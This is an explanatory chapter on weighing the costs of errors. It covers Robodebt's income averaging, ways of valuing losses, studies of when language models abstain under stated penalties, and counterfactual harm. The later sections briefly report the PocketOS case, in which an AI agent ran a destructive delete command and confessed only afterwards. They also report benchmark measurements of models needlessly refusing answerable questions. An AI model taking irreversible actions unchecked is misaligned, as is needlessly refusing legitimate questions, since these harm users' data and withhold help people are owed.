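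The scheme relied on income averaging. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year, so the calculation spread the year's income evenly across all 26 fortnights. Suppose a benefit of A$500 a fortnight falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$200. Someone works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight without claiming anything, then loses the job and correctly draws the full A$500 for the other 13 fortnights. The year's income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. At that income the benefit would be A$100. The calculation therefore shows an overpayment of A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, although the person owes nothing.

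Averaging works for people with steady incomes but gives wrong results for people who move in and out of work, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The Royal Commission found that the method, as the government used it, was inaccurate and did not comply with the country's social security law.

Before Robodebt, government employees investigated mismatches between the two sets of income figures to see whether there had been an overpayment. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *When Algorithms Rule, Values Can Wither*, the new system treated every mismatch as an overpayment. It sent a letter in every case, and the recipient had to prove otherwise, sometimes for claims seven years old. If the recipient did not reply, the system passed the case to a debt collector.

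The scheme counted money for the budget as a gain but left out the losses to recipients. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Markers on the files of vulnerable people should have excluded them from the scheme or got them more help, but often lapsed. The Commission also heard from mothers whose sons had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them for debts. In her preface, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes remarks on how little thought anyone had given to the scheme's effect on recipients.

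Leaving out a loss of this kind greatly changes the threshold for acting. Suppose that a letter costs A$5 to send and handle, a real overpayment is worth A$2,000 to the budget, and wrongly pursuing someone does A$1,000 worth of harm. An agency that counts all three should send the letter only if the chance of a real overpayment is above 33.5%. If it ignores the harm to the recipient, the threshold falls to 0.25%. Even that assumes that false debts bring in nothing. When a frightened person pays money they don't owe, a budget that counts only receipts records a gain, and the agency has no financial reason to care whether the debt is real. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese, as prime minister, quoted the Commission's statement that people were "traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

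The A$2,000 figure also depends on whose losses count. An overpayment that nobody recovers costs taxpayers A$2,000, but the recipient still has the money. Counting everyone's gains and losses would therefore make the harm of missing the overpayment much less than A$2,000. It would consist mainly of the unfairness to others and the encouragement to claim wrongly.

*Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report, estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. Some counts are higher, such as the 526,000 people given in Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*. After heavy public criticism from 2016, the government announced in November 2019 that it would stop raising debts from averaged income alone. In 2020 it settled a class action and decided to cancel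 every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. By the time of the Commission's report, most of the debts had been scrapped or repaid, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

The scheme failed even at its own goal of raising money. Eureka Street writes that it cost the government A$565.2 million instead of raising A$1.7 billion. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, a minister's remarks on the report, Shorten quotes a total cost of A$971.4 million. The figures are compatible if the smaller one is the net cost after subtracting about A$406 million that the scheme saved.

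A badly chosen cost ratio was only part of what went wrong with Robodebt. The debts were unlawful, however the harms were weighed. The calculation was also wrong for many people, as a better estimate of their income would have shown. But an agency that gives false debts no weight has little reason to pay for a better estimate, and it will see the old practice of having a person check each mismatch as an expense with no benefit. Giving false debts no weight helps to explain why such an inaccurate method lasted four years.

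### Ways of putting a size on a loss

A designer who wants to include the losses of the people affected needs figures for those losses, and the quickest way to get them is to ask experts. Doctors know how often a delayed diagnosis kills and engineers know what a crash does to a body, so they can describe the consequences better than anyone. But they have no special authority on how much each consequence matters. The seven pathologists in Douglas's example were experts on rat livers, but they had not been trained to weigh a case of cancer among the public against a cost to a paper mill.

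Designers can also infer from experienced people's past decisions how heavily those people weighed one kind of error against another. This method draws on decisions that had real consequences, and on knowledge that people often cannot put into words. But it also copies their faults. For example, an analyst who used Robodebt's letters to infer the harm of each kind of error would conclude that a false debt does almost none.

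To put a monetary figure on deaths, governments often use the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay to reduce small risks or accept to take them on. If each of 100,000 people would pay $80 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $8 million to prevent one expected death, and that total is the value of a statistical life. The figure is useful for deciding whether to build a crash barrier, because nobody knows in advance whom the barrier will save. But none of those people has agreed to die for $8 million. The value also rises with income, because people with half as much money might pay only $40, which would halve it. An agency can avoid valuing poor people's lives at less by using one average for everyone, but that is an ethical choice that doesn't follow from the payments.

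Another method is to question the people who would bear the loss. In a standard gamble, an interviewer asks a patient to choose between living with a condition, such as the loss of a leg, and an imaginary operation that either cures it or kills. The interviewer varies the risk of death until the patient can't choose. If that happens at 10%, the patient treats losing the leg as a tenth as bad as dying. The answers can change with the wording, and people who have lived with a disability often rate it as less bad than people who only imagine it do. The results also depend on who answers, and somebody too ill or distressed to reply to a debt letter probably won't fill in a survey about such letters.

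The Royal Commission's recommendations partly address this. It wanted the government to consult advocacy groups before changing the social security system, and the agency to consult its frontline staff when designing new programs. Both groups hear about losses that never appear in a budget. It also recommended that agencies record the basis for the assumptions behind their savings estimates, and publish the rules and algorithms of automated systems so that independent experts could examine them. Silk (2021), in *Who Is Accountable for Inductive Risk in AI?*, observes that unless these are published, people harmed by an algorithm have to prove it wrong without being able to see the evidence of its success.

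Developers of language models mostly describe the losses from errors in words. In its constitution of January 2026, a long document on how its Claude models should think and behave, Anthropic asks the model to consider how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect. In its Model Spec, the corresponding document, OpenAI asks its models to weigh the harm that side effects could do, to check with the user before a step that could do significant harm, and to prefer steps that are easy to undo. An expected-loss calculation uses factors like these, but neither company provides a table of losses, so the model has to estimate their size in each case.

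Principles stated in words can cover cases that nobody foresaw. A general principle about irreversible harm applies to the PocketOS deletion, but the rule about git commands, read literally, did not. However, a reader cannot tell from "severe" whether losing a company's bookings is 10 or 10,000 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question. Two models trained on the same sentence could differ by that much, and both developers could say they had followed it. The companies also wrote the principles, so a car-rental customer who loses a booking has had no more say over the wording than they would have had over a number.

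### The same total on different people

There is more than one way to combine losses, even when the list of them is complete and accurate. Expected loss adds them up, and the total doesn't show who bears them. Suppose a benefits agency can ask each of 1,000 claimants to spend 10 minutes uploading payslips before it raises any debts. If it skips this check, it will wrongly pursue one claimant, who will spend 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, clearing the matter up. Each policy takes 10,000 minutes of claimants' time, so a system that minimizes total minutes ranks them equally.

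Most people would prefer the payslips. One explanation is that minutes are a poor measure of harm. Ten minutes is a nuisance, while 167 hours could lead to someone losing a job, so the second policy does more harm in total and the designer should have used a different unit. For example, if harm grew with the square of the time, the first policy would do 1,000 × 10² = 100,000 units of harm and the second 10,000² = 100 million.

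Some philosophers think the second policy would be worse even if the unit were right, because they compare the complaints that individuals could make. Under the first policy nobody can complain of more than ten lost minutes, while under the second one person can complain of 167 hours. Taken strictly, this view would require the agency to impose the ten minutes on a million claimants to spare that one person, which would use up about 19 years of people's time. A designer who wants to protect individuals without accepting this result has to give extra weight to large losses, and how much extra is another value judgement.

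If the agency picked the unlucky claimant by a fair lottery, each of the 1,000 would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 10,000 minutes, for an expected loss of 10 minutes. They might then have no reason to object to the second policy in advance, unless they particularly feared a large loss. Robodebt's errors, however, fell on people with irregular work rather than at random, and did the most harm to those least able to dispute a letter. Separate totals of the scheme's errors for people with steady and irregular incomes would have revealed this, while a single total would not.

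### Losses without a common scale

All these methods assume that losses can be measured on one scale, which some philosophers deny. A patient might have to risk either her hearing in one ear or her sense of smell, and be unable to say that one loss is worse. If she found them equally bad, a payment of $100 for accepting one of them should settle the matter. If the payment leaves her as undecided as before, the losses were not equal, and neither was worse. Philosophers call such losses incommensurable, or incomparable. The distress of the people whom Robodebt treated as cheats may be incommensurable with the money the government hoped to save. If so, no amount of money measures that distress, including the A$1,000 in the calculation above.

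The usual reply is that any system that acts puts an implicit price on losses, whether or not anyone states it. A hospital that buys a scanner for $1 million per life saved, but rejects one that would cost $5 million per life, behaves as if a life were worth something between the two. Its choices affect which patients live, even if its managers find the figure offensive and refuse to discuss it. Rudner similarly argued that scientists who make value decisions unconsciously leave part of their method uncontrolled.

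The reply is right that a fixed threshold trades one loss for another, but the price this implies may not be a correct measure of anything. The patient may have to choose between losses, and her choice won't show that she found one worse. Inconsistent choices also imply no single price, as when one department of the hospital spends $5 million to save a life while another refuses to spend $1 million. An economist would call this a waste, since moving money between the departments would save more lives for the same budget. That is a strong argument for consistency when the losses are of the same kind, such as deaths, but a weaker one when one department prevents deaths and the other prevents pain.

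Instead of assigning a number to each harm, designers can forbid certain actions. A prohibition applies to what the system does, so it can leave the rest of the agency's work unaffected. An infinite penalty on an outcome works differently. If a false debt carried one, even a one-in-a-billion chance of a false debt would outweigh any possible benefit, and the agency could never recover anything. The government announced a prohibition in November 2019. It put no figure on anyone's distress, and it gave up whatever savings averaged income alone might still have brought in. Anyone with access to the records could check whether the agency was following it.

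## Whether language models act on the costs they are told

A language model may not act on the costs of its errors even when its instructions state them. Researchers have tested this mostly with exam questions. They tell a model how many points it loses for a wrong answer, allow it to decline to answer, and count how often it declines.

### Abstention as a third choice

The pneumonia system had two options, treating the patient or sending them home. Many systems can also abstain, which means declining to answer or act, or passing the case to someone else. In 1970, C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition machine should reject an input instead of classifying it.

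Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and silence scores 0. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × L. That is better than silence when

p > L / (1 + L)

For L = 8 the threshold is 8/9, or 89%. A model that is 95% sure should answer, because its expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55. A model that is 80% sure should stay silent, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 8 = −0.8. The threshold is 50% for L = 1 and 99% for L = 100. (This is the earlier formula with new labels. Compared with silence, a wrong answer costs L, and silence costs 1 when the answer would have been right.)

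When L is 0, as in tests that count only correct answers, the threshold is also 0, so a model should answer everything. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), and in a later paper in *Nature*, that scoring by accuracy alone therefore rewards guessing. A model that doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions scores 0 if it leaves them blank. If it guesses, it scores about 25 and gives about 75 wrong answers. A developer who chooses between two such models by score will pick the one that guesses.

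Training can create the same incentive to guess. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a common way of training models to reason, a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Honesty over Accuracy* that guessing is then never worse than abstaining. But this incentive doesn't by itself determine what a model will do after training, when a prompt describes different scoring.

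### Stating the penalty in the prompt

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models four-option multiple-choice questions under four scoring schemes. The models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, dated from 2024 and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The questions came from medical licensing exams (MedQA), a test covering 57 subjects (MMLU) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Refusing to answer scored 0 under every scheme.

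The table gives average results on GPQA as a fraction of the score for answering every question correctly. "Three prompts" is a method described below.

| Points for a correct / wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Scoring not stated | Scoring stated | Three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 89% | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 |
| +1 / −4 | 80% | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 |
| +4 / −1 | 20% | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
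| +8 / −1 | 11% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The models got a little under half of these questions right, so with a penalty of 8 they should have refused most of them. Stating the penalty barely changed the score, and a model that refused every question would easily have beaten the average. In the last two schemes a model should always answer, because even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right, which is above the threshold. Some models still refused, which lowered their scores slightly.

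Wu and colleagues also tried a scheme in which a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. The best policy was to refuse every time, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. When the researchers replaced the science questions with a game of chance that had four options and the same scoring, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. So the models could represent the loss and reason about it, but they mostly did not act on it when they also had to work on a hard question.

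The models scored better when the researchers used one prompt to get an answer, another to ask how likely that answer was to be right, and a third to ask whether to submit it, given that probability and the scoring. Using separate prompts cut the GPQA loss under the harshest penalty by more than half, while asking for the same three steps in a single response made almost no difference. Separate prompts also helped two models trained to reason at length, raising o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23.

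Even with separate prompts, most of the high-penalty scores on GPQA stayed well below zero, the score for not answering at all. Poor calibration probably explains much of this. GPT-4o scored −0.05 when the penalty for an error was 8 points but −1.12 when it was only 4. This would happen if GPT-4o often claimed a confidence between 80% and 89%, which is high enough to answer under the 4-point penalty but not the 8-point one, while being right only about half the time. Wu and colleagues found that models gave better-calibrated probabilities when the second prompt showed them only the letter they had chosen, without the reasoning behind it.

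Mohamadi and colleagues raised the penalty much further. They tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with penalties of 1, 5, 25 and 100 points and with no stated penalty. On school maths problems the models almost never abstained, whatever the penalty. They never abstained in about 70,000 responses to 1,273 medical questions. The most accurate model was wrong about 6% of the time, so with a penalty of 100 it would average about 0.94 − 0.06 × 100 = −5.06 points a question.

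The researchers call the models "penalty-blind", but the label fits the GPQA results less well. GPT-4o abstained on 5% of GPQA questions with no stated penalty and on 21% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek's chat model went from 2% to 11%. These increases were far too small, since a penalty of 100 justifies answering only with at least 99% confidence, and no model got more than about three quarters of the GPQA questions right. Because some models did abstain on GPQA, where the prompt had the same format, the complete lack of abstentions on the medical questions is surprising.

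On one maths problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek's chat model wrote that the question was ambiguous, mentioned the penalty, and drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply. It still answered with a number, which was wrong. The model wrote this reasoning before its final answer, so the reasoning could have affected the answer, whereas the PocketOS agent confessed only after it had acted.

### Putting the penalty into training

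Mohamadi and colleagues then changed the reward. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −L for a wrong answer. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and repeated the training with different values of L.

With the penalty L set to 0, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With L = 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2%. With L = 20, it stopped answering altogether. This was an overreaction even for that penalty, because the model trained with L = 10 averaged 0.56 points a puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, while a model that never answers scores 0.

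A larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, showed a smoother trade-off on competition maths problems:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removed about 5 wrong answers and one correct answer in every 100 questions. Raising it from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 more wrong answers, along with 19 correct ones. The second increase is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than about 7.6 times as bad as a correct answer is good. These figures may be slightly too favorable, because the researchers reported results on the same problems they had used to choose which version of each model to keep.

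When a model abstains, the question can also go to another system. The researchers passed each maths problem through the five models in turn, starting with the most cautious, until one gave an answer. Together, the five models got 90.0% of the problems right and 10.0% wrong. Without the last model, which was trained with no penalty, the other four got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. The last model answered nearly everything the others had declined, and got most of it wrong. Passing a case on makes people safer only if the recipient is more likely to be right or can also decline.

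### Questions with different costs

Each test so far assigned the same cost to every wrong answer. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate cost for a wrong answer to each of its 15,000 questions. Half the questions have an answer and come from 17 existing tests in fields such as medicine, law and programming. The other half come from AbstentionBench, a collection of questions that lack necessary information or rest on a false premise, so the right response is to refuse or ask for clarification.

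The researchers used seven language models as judges to estimate how much harm a wrong answer to each question would do. A judge saw four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm, assuming that an ordinary adult relied on it. At least two judges looked at each group of four, and more did if they disagreed. A statistical model then turned the choices from 18,750 groups into one number per question. On this scale, if one error scores 8 and another scores 2, a judge comparing the two should pick the first as worse 80% of the time.

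The median cost of a wrong answer is 2, where a correct answer is worth 1. The researchers chose this figure by analogy with psychological findings that people weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains. Costs range from 0.07 to 105. Recommending the wrong drug for a woman with trembling hands, when the question gives no diagnosis, costs 14.6. An error about the body symmetry of an obscure organism costs 0.9.

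Lei and colleagues checked the judges against 25 graduate students, who ranked 1,500 of the questions in the same way. The correlation between the rankings was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people and models broadly agree about which errors are worse. There is less support for the estimates of how much worse they are, because the method measures how consistently judges pick one error over another. If every judge agreed that losing $101 is worse than losing $100, the method would rate the first loss as many times worse. Six of the seven judges were also among the models tested, though the top scorer and the two GPT models compared below were not judges.

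The scoring also puts a price on needless refusals, since a person who gets no answer has to look for help elsewhere. A correct answer earns 1, as does refusing a question that has no answer. A wrong answer loses the question's cost L. Refusing a question that does have an answer loses C, which the researchers set at 2. If a question has an answer, the model should give its own when p − (1 − p) × L is at least −C, which means

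p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

With C = 2, the threshold for an error that costs 8 is 6/9, or 67%, instead of 89%. For errors that cost 2 or less, which is about half of the costs on the scale, the threshold is zero, so the model should always answer. But it must first work out whether the question has an answer.

The final measure, UtilityAUC, averages the score as the evaluator replaces more and more of a model's answers with refusals, starting with the ones the model is least confident in. It runs from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). In the main comparison, the researchers treated all of a model's answers as equally confident.

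Among the 20 models tested, Gemini 3.6 Flash came first with 0.823. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.730 and the older GPT-5 scored 0.735, although Sol answered far more questions correctly. The published rates show where Sol lost ground:

| Out of 100 questions of each kind | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Has an answer: correct | 61 | 75 |
| Has an answer: wrong | 25 | 22 |
| Has an answer: needlessly refused | 14 | 3 |
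| Has no answer: answered anyway | 20 | 38 |

Sol did better on every measure when questions had an answer, but it scored lower overall because it also answered questions it should have refused. When asked which of two named strangers was a prostitute, with no evidence about either, Sol picked one and Gemini 3.6 Flash refused. Sol's lower score therefore depends on the test's mix of questions, half of which call for refusal. Sol trails GPT-5 by so little that a somewhat lower share of such questions would probably put Sol ahead.

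The models' ranking also depends on C. It changed little for values between 0.5 and 4, but a lot from 16 upwards, where Sol rose because it rarely refuses needlessly. A helpline with plenty of staff and one with none could reasonably prefer different models.

The main comparison used each model's lowest reasoning setting, at which GPT-5 still reasoned a little and Sol did not reason at all. Lei and colleagues tested four other models with more reasoning. The share of questions each model answered correctly rose by 7 to 18 percentage points, but all four also refused fewer of the questions that had no answer. The overall score rose clearly for one model, barely changed for two and fell for the fourth. These results don't show how Sol would compare with GPT-5 if both reasoned at length.

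The prompts in *UtilityBench* did not tell the models the costs, so it tests whether they weigh consequences that they have to judge for themselves. In one experiment, four models received either a plain hint to answer only if they had enough information and were confident, or an instruction to first assess the real-world consequences of an error. The plain hint raised all four scores by 0.07 to 0.13. The instruction about consequences did better than the hint for one model and worse for the other three, and for two of those it was barely better than no instruction. But when the researchers asked models to state their confidence and used it to rank the answers, the scores rose in every comparison. So the models could express useful information about their own errors that they did not use when choosing whether to answer or refuse.

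### Beliefs that move with the stakes

A model that makes the wrong choice after reading the costs could have gone wrong in two places. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) separates them, using 200 cases built from 20 public datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education. In one case, a college must decide whether to offer academic support to a student who has passed none of nine courses. Unneeded support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the college should offer support if the chance of dropping out is above 100 / 1,100, or 9.1%.

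The researchers first showed a model the evidence alone, asked five times for the probability that the student would drop out, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they showed it the same evidence and the costs, and asked for a probability and a decision. The costs do not affect whether the student will drop out, so the probability should stay the same.

Suppose a model estimates that another student has a 30% chance of dropping out. After being told the costs, it lowers its estimate to 5% and decides against support. That decision fits the new estimate, but the costs have changed the estimate itself. If the model had kept its estimate at 30% and still decided against support, the decision would have contradicted the estimate. The two mistakes look the same in the final decisions, but a separate program that applied the threshold to the model's estimate would correct only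 the second.

Yamin and colleagues tested six small open models (at most 12 billion parameters), three from Google's Gemma 4 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family. They used five pairs of costs and eight ways of describing each choice, such as an insurance purchase or a bet. When the models replied without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability given in the same reply. Choosing at random would produce a contradiction half the time. Model size made little difference. The probabilities the models gave also shifted by 16 to 24 percentage points when the models were told the costs, after allowing for random variation.

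Reasoning before the decision reduced contradictions to between 5% and 8% of cases for three of the larger models, but the rate for the others was still 15% to 50%. Reasoning also didn't reliably stop the probabilities from changing.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on a narrow set of examples. Each example paired the model's original probability with the decision that followed from it under the stated costs. Some models learned to give only the result and others to write out the calculation.

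Models trained to give only the result contradicted themselves less often in every comparison, and their probabilities now moved by only 2 to 12 points. The best three models trained to write out the calculation contradicted themselves in under 2% of decisions when the choice was presented in a familiar form.

To test whether the models had learned a general method, the researchers left some subjects and some descriptions out of the training. The models' use of the costs carried over well to new subjects. Of the six models that gave only the result, five had a rate of contradictions within 3 percentage points of their rate on familiar subjects, and the sixth had a lower rate. New kinds of description were harder. When training had left out a whole class, such as bets and trades, the same models still had contradictions in 16% to 43% of decisions. Three of the models that wrote out the calculation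 did worse on such descriptions than they had before fine-tuning. New descriptions hardly affected how steady the models kept the probability, but the shift doubled or tripled on new subjects.

In another test, the researchers removed one or both costs from half of the cases and substituted an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as one saying that the support takes 45 minutes to arrange. If either cost is missing there is no threshold, so the model should give its probability, name what is missing and make no decision. The original models, replying directly, correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, in only 11% to 43% of cases. After fine-tuning, the smallest Gemma model did so in 85% of cases and the others in at least 93%.

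This matters outside the laboratory because the people who give a model a task often don't say how harmful each kind of error would be. A model that decides anyway behaves as if one kind of error were some number of times worse than another, just as a classifier does when nobody has set its threshold, and the user never sees that number.

Models trained to spot missing costs were worse at making decisions when the costs were given, and their decisions contradicted their own probabilities in 12% to 27% of those cases. The researchers therefore used one model to check for missing costs and another to decide. For five of the six base models, this pair was the most accurate option, handling 88% to 99% of cases correctly from start to finish. Giving each step its own computation helped, as it did with the separate prompts used by Wu and colleagues.

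These results measure only coherence, so a model that gives the failing student an unrealistically low 1% chance of dropping out, and refuses support on that basis, would still score perfectly. The models tested were also small. Yamin and colleagues cite earlier evaluations in which frontier models, the most capable ones available, were imperfect but fairly coherent.

### One fixed penalty or costs supplied at the time

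Training a separate model for each penalty changed behaviour more reliably than stating the penalty in a prompt. But a general assistant can't use one fixed penalty, because a wrong answer to the same question may have very different consequences in a hospital and in a quiz app. If declining to answer scores 0, the penalties in *UtilityBench* would require a model to answer only above confidence thresholds ranging from about 7% to 99%.

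Mohamadi and colleagues tried to get both advantages by training a single model with penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 in random order and stating the current penalty in the prompt. The model abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but only by 8 percentage points between the lowest and the highest, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models. A model trained with a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. This is probably because a model that ignores the number in its prompt receives exactly the same average reward as it would under a constant 3.6, so it can improve for a long time without learning to use the number.

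Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence and have ordinary code compare that confidence with L / (1 + L). In the same study, this approach did about as well as the separately trained models when errors carried no penalty, and slightly worse when the penalty was 1. With a penalty of 10, it got 43% of the problems right, while the separately trained models got 63% right with nearly the same share of errors. This goes against what Autor and colleagues found for image classifiers, which did better when the penalties were introduced after training.

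The difference may come from the quality of the probabilities. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing in the language model's results, so the model rarely stated a confidence between those figures. Raising it to 91% excluded many answers, most of them correct. A threshold can't separate correct answers from wrong ones if the model gives both the same confidence. Since this was one model on one kind of problem, finer-grained confidence might well remove the difference.

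Yamin and colleagues' fine-tuned models did learn to use costs that varied from one prompt to the next. Their training examples showed the correct decision for each pair of costs, whereas Mohamadi's model received only a reward after each attempt and had to work out how the costs should affect its decisions. Yamin's models also needed only a short calculation to decide, with no hard maths problem to solve first. Either difference could explain the better result. For now, a developer who relies on costs in a prompt would do well to check whether changing only the stated cost changes the model's behaviour.

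### From answers to actions

An agent faces difficulties that these tests leave out. In the abstention tests with a stated penalty, the prompt always offered the option of declining. No prompt offered the PocketOS agent that option before its delete command. The agent would have had to notice for itself that it was making a decision with something at risk, because the interface treated the command like any other request. Nobody had told it the cost of an error either, and only the test with missing costs resembles that situation.

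Declining is also simpler in an exam, where it scores 0 or loses a fixed amount. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. An exam question also stands alone, while an agent's risks accumulate over many actions. If each of 100 commands has an independent 1% chance of doing harm, the chance that none of them does is about 37%.

An agent can often do better than answer or decline by checking the facts first. Before deleting a volume, for example, it can find out whether the volume holds live data, which may take seconds and make it nearly certain instead of guessing. Lei and colleagues gave their models no tools, so the scores don't show which of the 20 would have checked first.

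## Harm as making someone worse off than they would have been

In the calculations so far, a loss depends only on the action and the outcome. A patient's death counts as the same loss whether the disease or the treatment caused it. Many people would object, because failing to save a patient is different from killing one. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turns this distinction into a formula that a program can use.

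The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so its survival rate is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction that nobody can foresee, so its survival rate is also 80%. A system that evaluates treatments only by survival rate would therefore rate the two equally.

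Sorting the patients by what would have happened to them without treatment shows the difference. Richens and colleagues assume that the allergy is equally common among those who would have lived and those who would have died.

| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would have died untreated, but live | 30 | 40 |
| Would have lived untreated, and live | 50 | 40 |
| Would have died untreated, and die | 20 | 10 |
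| Would have lived untreated, but die | 0 | 10 |

Treatment 2 saves ten more people than treatment 1, but it also kills ten who needed no treatment. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, but cite no evidence for this.

### The formulas

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm is the counterfactual comparative account, which holds that an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. "Counterfactual" refers to what would have happened in circumstances that did not occur. Richens and colleagues compare the action with a specified default, such as giving a placebo or following standard care. They define counterfactual harm as how much worse off the person is than she would have been under that default.

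Let U be utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the person (the reverse of a decision cost). Someone takes action a, and the outcome is y. Let y* be an outcome that the default action might have produced instead. Then

harm = the sum over all y* of P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

benefit = the sum over all y* of P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y) − U(y*))

P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what happened. The "max" sets negative differences to zero, so the first formula counts only cases where the person could have done better, and the second only cases where she could have done worse.

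Suppose survival has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0, and a patient dies after treatment 2. Half of the patients who die this way would have survived without treatment, so the harm is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Before the treatment, her chance of dying from it is 20%, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero.

For any one patient, the benefit minus the harm is simply the change in her utility compared with the default. Averaging over patients gives the first theorem in the paper:

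expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default = expected benefit − expected harm

For treatment 1, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 − 0, and for treatment 2, 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.4 − 0.1, where the right side of each equation is benefit minus harm. A system that maximises expected utility, or equivalently minimises expected loss, chooses using only the left side, so it will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit.

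To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty. Their harm-penalised utility is

V = U − λ × harm

where λ is the system's harm aversion. Each unit of harm already lowers U by one unit, so it now counts 1 + λ times. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

### Harm aversion and risk aversion

A cautious designer might try to get the same result by penalising uncertainty, as investors often do. Richens and colleagues use an investment to show how the two approaches differ. Alice has invested $80, and her return has a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number up to 20, cancel it and give back the $80, or make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return. The default is to leave the investment alone.

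An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20, for an average return of $2,000. If Alice would have lost $100 without the assistant, she now loses $2,000.

A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty for variance. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it equals 10,000 with or without the extra $10. If the penalty is 0.004 per unit of variance, the trade scores 110 − 40 = 70 and cancelling scores 80, so the assistant cancels, although the trade would have left Alice $10 better off whatever the market did. With a much smaller penalty, it enlarges the investment instead, and no penalty leads it to choose the trade. Variance measures all of Alice's uncertainty, including the part she accepted when she invested, which the assistant did not cause.

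The trade incurs no harm penalty, because it never leaves Alice worse off than the default. But a harm-averse assistant prefers it to multiplying the investment by 20 only if λ is at least about 12. Multiplying the investment adds $1,900 to the expected return and does about $158 of expected harm. With λ = 5, this option scores 2,000 − 5 × 158 = 1,210, against 110 for the trade. The assistant therefore chooses it and exposes Alice to a loss of thousands of dollars, so harm aversion does not replace a limit on extreme losses.

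Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a published model, fitted to randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose reduces a patient's symptoms. The default was a dose of zero. The model's expected improvement was greatest at 19.3 mg a day, and a harm aversion of 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. Giving up 0.2% of the improvement avoided half of the expected harm, and giving up 2% avoided 90% of it.

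These reductions sound large partly because there was so little harm to begin with. For a dose of 19.3 mg, the paper's formula with the model's parameters gives an expected improvement of about 10.4 points on the symptom scale and an expected harm of about 0.005 points. Only about 4 patients in 1,000 would do worse than with no drug, so even a heavy penalty changed the dose by just 2 mg.

The harm in this example is also calculated, and nobody has checked it against patients. The calculation treats the model's random terms as differences between patients, but when researchers pool several trials, such terms usually describe differences between the trials. Utility here means only the reduction in symptoms, so the harm leaves out side effects, a common reason for lowering the dose of an antipsychotic.

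### When conditions change

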